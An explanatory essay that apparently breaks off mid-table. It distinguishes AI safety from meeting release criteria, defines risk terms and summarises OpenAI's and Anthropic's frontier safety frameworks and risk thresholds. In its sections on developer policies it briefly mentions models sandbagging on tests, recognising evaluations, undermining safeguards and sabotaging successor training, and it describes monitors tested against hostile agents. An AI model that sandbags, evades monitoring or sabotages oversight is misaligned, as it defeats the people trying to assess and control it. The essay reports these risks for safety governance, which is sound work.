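# What it means for an AI system to be safe, as distinct from meeting release criteria

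## What the words safe, risk and release mean

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually test a new system before they release it to the public. They compare the results with release criteria, which are conditions that the company or a regulator has set. If the system meets them, the company may release it, and people often then say that the system is safe. Under this decision rule, the criteria determine whether the company may release the system, but whether the system is safe depends on what it does once people use it.

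### A claim and a decision

An AI system can meet its release criteria and still be unsafe, or be safe without meeting them. The same is true of cars in the many countries that require regular inspections. A car can pass on Monday with a brake hose that will split on Tuesday, because the mechanic measured how well the brakes worked but could not see inside the hose. Another car may be in perfect order but barred from the road because its owner forgot to book the inspection. Similarly, a chatbot may pass every required test and then give dangerous advice on a subject the tests left out. A program that sorts one office's mail may be harmless but lack permission to run because nobody has finished the paperwork.

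The same model can meet the criteria for one kind of release and fail them for another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm to expect from the hacking abilities of the most advanced models under different kinds of access. On its calibration for June 2026, the harm falls clearly below the proposed limit only if the company keeps the model for internal use. Public access through an API (an interface through which outside programs send requests to the model) puts the harm above the limit. Access for vetted customers could pass, but only if independent audits confirmed that the protections work. The dollar values behind these results are illustrative, but whatever the values, permission applies to a particular way of releasing a model.

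Adopting the rule "release only what is safe" would narrow the gap between being safe and meeting release criteria, but would not close it. The people applying the rule cannot directly check whether a system is safe, so in practice they require enough evidence of safety, and that evidence can mislead. Release decisions also depend on things other than danger, such as how much good the system would do.

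Some specialist documents distinguish a system's safety from the decision to release it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers or regulators can base deployment decisions on a safety case, which makes it an input to the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety justification and the decision as separate things that a decision-maker has to understand, along with the system in its context and how the choice was framed. On this scheme, a manager could fully understand the safety argument and still not be ready to make the decision.

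### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from safety engineering, which developed them for machines and industrial plant.

**Harm** is damage to people, property or the environment and, on wider definitions, to society. A burnt hand is a harm. A **hazard** is a possible source of harm, so the hot ring of a cooker is a hazard even in an empty house. The machine-safety standard ISO 12100 adds a step between the two, the "hazardous situation", in which a person comes within the hazard's reach. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies this sequence to robots controlled by a language model. The distinction is useful because harm can be prevented at more than one point. A parent can remove the hazard by turning the ring off, or prevent the hazardous situation by keeping a child out of the kitchen while the ring is hot. Usage varies,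 and OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls a potential danger an "AI hazard".

**Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for advanced AI, gives this as the standard engineering definition, and Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, multiplies the two. Suppose a cooker burns somebody once in ten years, at a cost of £100 each time. The risk is £10 a year. If the cooker also has a fault that will burn the house down once in 10,000 years, at a cost of £300,000, that risk is £30 a year, which is three times as large even though the fire will almost certainly never happen.

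The sum works only if somebody knows the probabilities. **Uncertainty** is lack of knowledge that can't be expressed as well-founded probabilities, including not knowing which outcomes are possible. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) contrasts roulette, where a player knows the odds, with a choice between two dinner parties, where a guest does not. He holds that nearly all real decisions resemble the dinner parties, and that people who treat them as roulette have chosen to simplify. One of his examples is a driver who responds to better brakes by driving faster. An engineer cannot work out the probability of that from the design.

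It also matters whether a statement about AI refers to a model, a system or a deployment. The **model** is the trained network, a program that has learned its behaviour from data. The **system** is the model together with its tools and safeguards. The **deployment** is the system in use by particular people in a particular setting. These are roughly like an engine, a car, and that car driven by a learner on an icy road. A passenger who knows only that the engine is sound knows little about how safe the drive is. Releasing a model means making it available to others, so a company that uses a new model only internally has deployed it without releasing it.

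**Safeguards** are measures that reduce the chance or severity of harm. A cooker may have a child lock. An AI system may refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit who gets access, and its operator may monitor how people use it. **Residual risk** is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. **Marginal risk** is the risk that a release adds to what already exists, and it can be small even when the product is dangerous. For example, a sixth shop selling kitchen knives on a street that already has five adds very little risk.

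**Release criteria** are the conditions that a developer or regulator sets for making a system available. A swimming pool, for example, may open only if a lifeguard is on duty and the chlorine reading is within range. Staff can check both before opening, when they cannot yet know whether a swimmer will get into trouble later that day. Good criteria are a best guess at what will make such trouble unlikely.

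### Three blanks in the word "safe"

The word "safe" is incomplete, much as "far" is. Calling a system safe doesn't specify which harms it is safe from, who is using it and where, or how safe it is.

Hansson asks of a bridge, "safe against what?" Its engineers are undisputedly held responsible if it collapses. But people also climb the arches, dive from the deck and throw things at boats below. Criminals use the dark corners, and some people jump to their deaths. Traditionally, designers aren't responsible for most of this, and Hansson leaves open whether they should be. The argument he gives for holding them responsible is that they can often solve problems that later users cannot. For example, a high railing adds little to the cost if it is part of the original design. But nobody can foresee every use and misuse of a structure that will stand for generations, and it seems odd to hold designers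 responsible for what they could not have foreseen.

The same dispute exists in AI, where misuse is a much larger share of the concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines safety to cover harm from malicious misuse as well as from malfunction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm and uses "security" for resistance to deliberate attack. Under this second definition, tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code exposes a security failure, which may then cause a safety failure. Two people using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the chatbot is safe even if they agree on all the facts about it.

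Safety also depends on the setting in which a system is used. Researchers at a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation in 2025 agreed on this, though they could not settle on one concise definition of safety. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but can do more harm in the home of a person who needs assistance. Scale also matters, since a fleet of self-driving cars that all make the same mistake does more damage than one bad driver. For a general-purpose model, the setting is hard to specify. Habli observes that developers often present such models as independent of context and deliberately avoid naming a purpose. Others then have no stated setting in which to judge a developer's claim that its model is safe.

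Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and adds that one has to ask "unacceptable to whom". He also notes that this freedom is rarely certain, so an honest claim includes a degree of confidence as well as a level of risk.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a model sentence in which a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". This is much better than "safe" alone because it specifies a use and a place. But "acceptably" doesn't tell the reader how much risk is acceptable, and the sentence doesn't specify which harms count, so a reader can't tell whether it covers leaked documents or only wrong summaries. The same work also describes a marginal safety claim, that a system is at least as safe as its predecessor on certain tests. This defines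 the acceptable level of risk by comparison, which is easier to check, but a system can meet that standard and still have all its predecessor's faults.

### How many harms the word covers

The first blank has become harder to fill because "safety" now covers more than it did. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued that words for harm tend to broaden over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Its meaning broadened horizontally to new kinds of cases, such as adults at work, and vertically to milder cases, such as single or unintended acts.

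Fearnley and Habli start from the dominant definition in safety science, under which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that in AI the meaning of "safety" has expanded horizontally, to two new kinds of harm, and vertically, to less severe harm. One new kind is systemic injustice. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for instance, counted biased outputs and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. The other is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI might end or permanently cripple human civilisation. The vertical expansion runs from death, injury and severe psychological damage to everyday emotional harm, such as the low mood or dependence that a companion chatbot may encourage.

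They take no position on whether this is progress. Wider safety work can catch harms that a narrow assessment would miss, and it pushes writers of safety cases to specify which harms they mean. But they quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". They also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company passes off general improvements in a model as advances in safety.

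Their evidence is a collection of statements by institutes, researchers and lawmakers. It shows convincingly that the wide usage exists, but it is weaker as a history of that usage. Lin and colleagues trace worries about the safety of AI back to the mid-2000s, when the subject was the long-term danger from hypothetical machines of general or superhuman intelligence. So although existential risk is new to "safety" as engineers use the word, it was part of the AI usage from near the beginning. Fearnley and Habli partly concede this in a footnote, where they explain that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular.

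In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This covers any such harm, including biased hiring and bioterrorism. They reject two narrower conceptions, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

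Part of their case is that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, because both were in the text it learned from, and a field that studies only the second will miss the connection. The engineering conception would also exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, which most people regard as central. Their practical argument is that a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent should prevent more harm than one that excludes some projects beforehand. They acknowledge the worry that catastrophic risks would then get less attention, but reply that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it deserved to. The definition still excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power over others and about justice for people whom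 AI has already harmed.

The practical argument assumes that the broad community would rank projects by merit, but it might instead drift towards harms that are easy to measure. Even if Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, they have defined a field of research, which researchers can make as broad as they like. A claim about one product has to be narrower, because no team can check a summarising tool against every harm that AI might do. Whoever vouches for the tool therefore has to name the harms they looked for. Fearnley and Habli reach a similar conclusion, urging people to say openly which conception of safety they are using.

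### Four accounts and one invented example

Once the harms are named, we still have to answer Hansson's other question, which is what it means to be safe against them. People currently give four answers. The first is that a system is safe when its risk is no greater than people are prepared to accept. The second is that it is safe when the source of harm is absent, as when a builder chooses fireproof material over flammable material that somebody must keep cool. The third is that it is safe when somebody has proved that it satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The fourth, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defends, is that safety belongs to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines rather than to any single component.

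A hypothetical company offers a coding agent, an AI system with internet access that writes and runs software for customers. The agent handles 10 million tasks a day. Before release, the company tested it on 30,000 tasks, and it passed because it took no seriously harmful action, such as wiping a customer's database or breaking into a stranger's server, in any of them.

The agent gets through 30,000 tasks in a little over four minutes at its normal pace. It met the criterion, and that will remain true whatever it does next week. "The agent is safe" is a claim about all the other tasks, and anyone who makes it still has to state which harms count as serious, whose computers the agent will work on, and how rare a harmful action has to be.

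## What developers and regulators require before release

The hypothetical coding agent had to pass one test of its behaviour. The companies that build the most advanced models set themselves more extensive conditions, which start from what a model can do. A model needs safeguards against people who want to make a biological weapon only if it can help them, and those safeguards must be strong before outsiders use it.

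The usual procedure has six steps. The company names the dangerous abilities, tests for them, and compares the results with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which its policy requires further safeguards or review. It then adds safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and signs off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) contains all six steps.

### From a dangerous ability to a signature

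OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting risk passes five tests. There must be a plausible way for the ability to lead to harm, and the company must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or to cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, approves the descriptions of how each harm might occur.

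This first step limits what "it met the criteria" can mean. A model that gave ruinous financial advice to ten thousand people would do a lot of damage without falling under any tracked category. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other policies, and in 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It keeps a second list of abilities that need more research, including a model's ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it. A danger can therefore be left off the main list either because it is too small or because nobody yet knows how to measure it. Requiring measurability is still sensible, since people have to apply the rule.

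The second step is testing, in which OpenAI tries to find the most a determined attacker could get from the model. Its testers therefore use a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent, including laboratory troubleshooting. Every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

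OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A model may also "sandbag", or do worse on a test than it would in real use. To account for this, OpenAI either finds a testing method that overcomes it or assumes a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability.

The developer then compares the model with two thresholds in each area. A model reaches **High** if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and **Critical** if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering without a human. In cybersecurity, a High model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended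 targets, while a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself.

A model is rated High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

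OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has reached a threshold, using the scores and "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. If the scores stay below the levels set in advance, the group may recommend no further action, and the model goes ahead without the extra safeguards. Until 2025, OpenAI's models passed this way. The company wrote that the models' own limitations had given it confidence that, in the tracked areas, "they were safe to deploy".

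A model that OpenAI rates High needs safeguards before release. Staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen in the proposed deployment, match each with a safeguard, and choose a measure and a pass mark for it. For a malicious user, OpenAI might show that the model reliably refuses, that monitors will catch the person in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. For a misaligned model, which would cause the harm on its own initiative, OpenAI might show that the model follows instructions even when they are vague, that people and other AI systems can stop a harmful action, or that the model lacks the internet access or passwords it would need.

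Each of these claims can be tested in its own way. For refusals, the company can hire people to attack the model and record how much effort they need to break it. For monitoring, it can train a deliberately hostile agent and count how often the monitors notice. OpenAI presents these as illustrations, not a fixed checklist. The safeguards have to deal sufficiently with "all plausible known vectors", so the argument doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

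In the fifth and least clearly defined step, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's ability, the possible harms, the evidence for the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI puts no number on "sufficiently". A cooker with a fire risk of £30 a year clearly fails if the limit is £20, but without a limit, two careful people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model passes.

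OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision on release and accepts whatever risk remains. The leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it where necessary. Separating the safety advice from the release decision is useful because readers of the record can see whether the leadership followed the advice. But the leadership that accepts the risk also runs the business that gains from the release.

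OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

By August 2026, OpenAI had said that its Astra model might have Critical cyber abilities. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring and its research environments. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It was also preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

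### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI also allows itself to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

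The clause is based on marginal risk, the idea that a safeguard does little good if people can cause the same harm by other means. The public acknowledgement is valuable because it prevents the company from lowering its requirements quietly. But under this clause, a model could fail one month and pass the next because of something a competitor did, with no change to the model or its safeguards. This can affect who gets to use a model, but whether a standard that changes in this way can define safety is a separate question.

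### What replaced Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had a stricter rule. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company would have had to stop if it could not meet that condition, whatever its competitors were doing.

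The third version of the policy, announced on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, gives the fullest explanation. The total risk from AI depends on several companies, and if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

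The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations cover four kinds of danger:

- help for people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons
- help for well-funded teams that want to develop new ones
- AI systems that could sabotage important work, for example by tampering with how a company trains their successors
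- AI that dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI itself

At each level, a developer should make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. For known weapons, for example, it should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously through filters, access controls and rewards for people who report weaknesses. But it does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt, and it says it cannot commit on its own to following all the industry recommendations.

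Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

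This leaves out a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

People who follow Anthropic disagree about how much it gave up. Holden Karnofsky, defending the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He says people had too easily got the impression that the commitments were irrevocable. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that abandoning a unilateral commitment to slow or stop is one reason to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is.

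*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes with reservations that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Its main argument is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure, but nobody knows whether it would have. Karnofsky is right that the pledge never fully bound the company, but it still had some force, because Anthropic had to rewrite it in public before acting against it.

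A company can also delay a model when no rule requires it to. In November 2026 Anthropic chose to postpone the first main stage of training for its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised its own standards for safety and security.

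### Reports in place of a fixed limit

Risk Reports now serve much of the pledge's former purpose. Anthropic has committed to publishing them every three to six months, and it also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Each report must describe the dangers, the evidence about the models, the protections, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must then explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

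Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a series of numbered claims, including that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" and that, if it did exist, Anthropic's protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company lists as one limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This gives readers far more information than simply reporting a pass would, but they must still guess what probability "somewhat likely" represents.

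A model could also satisfy every rule in the policy without being safe. Anthropic promises to acknowledge publicly when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems, but it can still release that model. If the comparison with other companies' systems plays a major role in the decision to release, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve the report.

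The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write such rules precisely. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit, so the year's progress is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, one year brings two normal years of progress, and because the gains multiply, the figure is 9 × 9 = 81.

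On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. The rules may change again, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported earlier that month that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

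### What the law adds

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. It serves as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and as a public summary of how the company follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

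The two OpenAI documents set different thresholds for serious harm. The one for regulators includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets its threshold for casualties in the "thousands". The document for regulators also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

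For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of increasing ability. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons are worded much like High and Critical. Manipulation has no tiers yet, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. So OpenAI can list a risk without setting a level that a model must stay below before release.

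The main test in the European code is whether a model's "systemic" risks, meaning severe and large-scale ones, are acceptable. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. As a safety margin, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes might undermine that judgement. Every six months, it reviews whether its most capable models need a new report. It can skip the update if, for example, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. That test only compares one model with another, and "acceptable" has no numerical definition, so OpenAI itself determines the limit it has agreed to observe.

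California's law mainly requires disclosure. According to a summary by the website TensorFeed, it took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and, before deploying a model, a report with details of the model and a summary of the risk assessment. The duty to publish a summary does not in itself limit how risky the model can be.

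Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. In a list that thezvi reproduces, Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on using models internally. Such provisions matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that President Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He proposes a law that would create this requirement. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test new models, and regulators could block commercial release, or even training and internal use, if they judged the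 risk unacceptable. Mathur lists independent auditors and limits on self-improving AI among Amodei's other proposals.

Under such a law, someone other than the developer could refuse permission. How often that happened would depend on the standard of proof. Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a system.

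The main documents compare as follows.

| Document | What is measured | Condition for release | Who decides | Does the text claim that a passing system is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 (OpenAI) | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement; strength of safeguards | High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm; Critical models need them during development too | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Only in part: it describes earlier models as "safe to deploy" in the tracked areas |
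| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | Tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; remaining risk | Remaining risk within acceptable levels, with a safety margin | OpenAI, through the same internal process | No: it calls the risk acceptable and provides for that judgement to lapse |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (Anthropic) | Four kinds of dangerous ability or use; remaining risk | Approval based on the company's own risk assessment; a promise to delay in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the Trust as well | No: Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks |
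| California's frontier AI law, as summarised by TensorFeed | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | Publication of a framework and a report | The developer | No: the duties in the summary concern publication |

### The case for criteria of this kind

Developers have a good practical reason to use such criteria because they have to decide now. Engineers can estimate the danger of a familiar machine from its accident record, but a new ability has no record. OpenAI says in a footnote that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. A company can test whether a model can help a novice build a weapon, and act on the result before anybody has tried to build one.

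In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted. In July 2026, it revised its threshold for automated AI research, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". Flexible rules let a company respond to what it learns, but they make it harder for outsiders to show that the company broke one.

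The other advantage is that outsiders can check whether a company did what it said it would, most clearly when a goal has a deadline. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but readers can at least see the original goal, the deadline and the result in one place.

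About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers might confirm that the right people received the right report on time, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that the system is safe.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out a more thorough check. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August Risk Report and much other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

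Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the findings. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's related report on the speed of Anthropic's research, and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

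## Safe as carrying an acceptable risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both write about keeping risk at acceptable levels, but neither gives a number for that level. This is a serious omission under the definition of safety that engineers use most, which says a system is safe if its risk is low enough to accept. Under that definition, nobody can call a system safe without some idea of how low its risk must be.

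### The definition

The best-known wording of this account is from William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which calls a thing safe "if its risks are judged to be acceptable". On this account, scientists and engineers measure the risk, and then the public or its representatives decide whether to accept it. For example, an engineer can tell a town that a new dam has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any year, but the town has to decide whether that chance is acceptable.

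The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use a similar definition in their Guide 51, quoted in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), where safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Habli likewise defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. He calls acceptability a social matter and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in judging it. They would need to know the benefits and risks, and who gets which.

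Unlike Lowrance, Guide 51 and Habli leave out the word "judged", which matters when people are wrong about a risk. A century ago many builders judged the risk of asbestos acceptable because they did not know how many people it would kill. By Lowrance's wording, asbestos was safe then and became unsafe when people learned more, which can't be right, since the fibres did the same damage throughout. The other two definitions avoid this problem but require another way to tell which risks are acceptable. One option is to ask what the people exposed would accept if they knew the size of the risk. By that test, a whole society could be wrong about whether something is safe.

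### Why engineers settle for a limit

The main argument for this account is that if "safe" meant free of all risk, the word would be useless, because it would apply to nothing that anyone wants to use. Healy (1978), in *What is hazardous?*, starts his list of the things that bear on acceptable risk with "nothing is absolutely safe". Even staircases and baths kill people. A building inspector would need a different word to distinguish a sound staircase from a rotten one. Healy adds that some benefit must compensate for any risk, as the usefulness of stairs does.

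Aviation and nuclear power use limits on risk as working rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several such limits. Under the US aviation regulator's guidance, the chance of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet flying 30 million hours a year at exactly that rate would have such a failure about once in 33 years.

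The UK's nuclear regulator uses two limits to judge the risk a plant poses to a member of the public. A chance of death above one in 10,000 per year of operation is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". In many industries that use two limits, the operator must keep reducing any risk that falls between them until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find this rule vague, and some think it makes companies too timid.

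Setting such a limit has advantages over judging case by case. If a company fixes the limit before it sees the estimate, it can't decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. A regulator can also express very different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and direct its effort where it will save the most lives. And a numerical limit leaves engineers free to find the cheapest way to meet it.

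But regulators have seldom worked these numbers out from first principles. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied them from other industries or countries, and the numbers do not agree. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations treat one in a billion, a chance 1,000 times smaller, as unacceptable. Differences between the activities may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

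The total risk a regulator allows also depends on how it divides up the dangers. US rocket launches used to have separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each of 30 in a million. The regulator later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. If it had instead divided the dangers into ten smaller categories and applied the 30-in-a-million limit to each, it would have allowed about three times as much risk in total. An AI developer that sets a separate limit for each dangerous ability has to watch for the same effect.

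### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

A **risk threshold** limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, whereas most thresholds in the companies' policies are capability thresholds, set by what a model can do. Drunk-driving laws show how the two are related. A government wants to limit the chance that a driver will kill somebody, but the police can't measure that at the roadside. They can measure the alcohol in the driver's breath, so the law limits that instead. If lawmakers had picked the limit without studying how fast the danger rises with each drink, it might be much too lax, and breath tests wouldn't reveal the mistake.

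Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies proceed in the same order. A company should first decide how much risk is too much. It should then trace the ways a model could lead to harm and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the resulting risk would exceed that limit. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide whether plants need new requirements.

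Suppose a government will accept at most 0.0001 extra disasters a year from one model, or one every 10,000 years. Suppose also that 1,000 people a year would try to cause such a disaster with the model's help, and that the model adds one in a million to each person's chance of success.

1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 extra disasters a year

This is one every 1,000 years, or ten times the limit. If safeguards stop 90% of the extra successes, the figure falls to 0.0001 a year and the model just passes.

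Working the same calculation backwards gives the capability threshold. With 1,000 people trying and no safeguards, the total reaches 0.0001 when the model raises each person's chance of success by one in ten million. Only models that help more than this need safeguards.

The verdict depends heavily on the inputs, as the next table shows.

| People who try each year | Extra chance for each | Extra disasters a year, no safeguards | With safeguards that stop 90% | Result against a limit of 0.0001 |
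|---|---|---|---|---|
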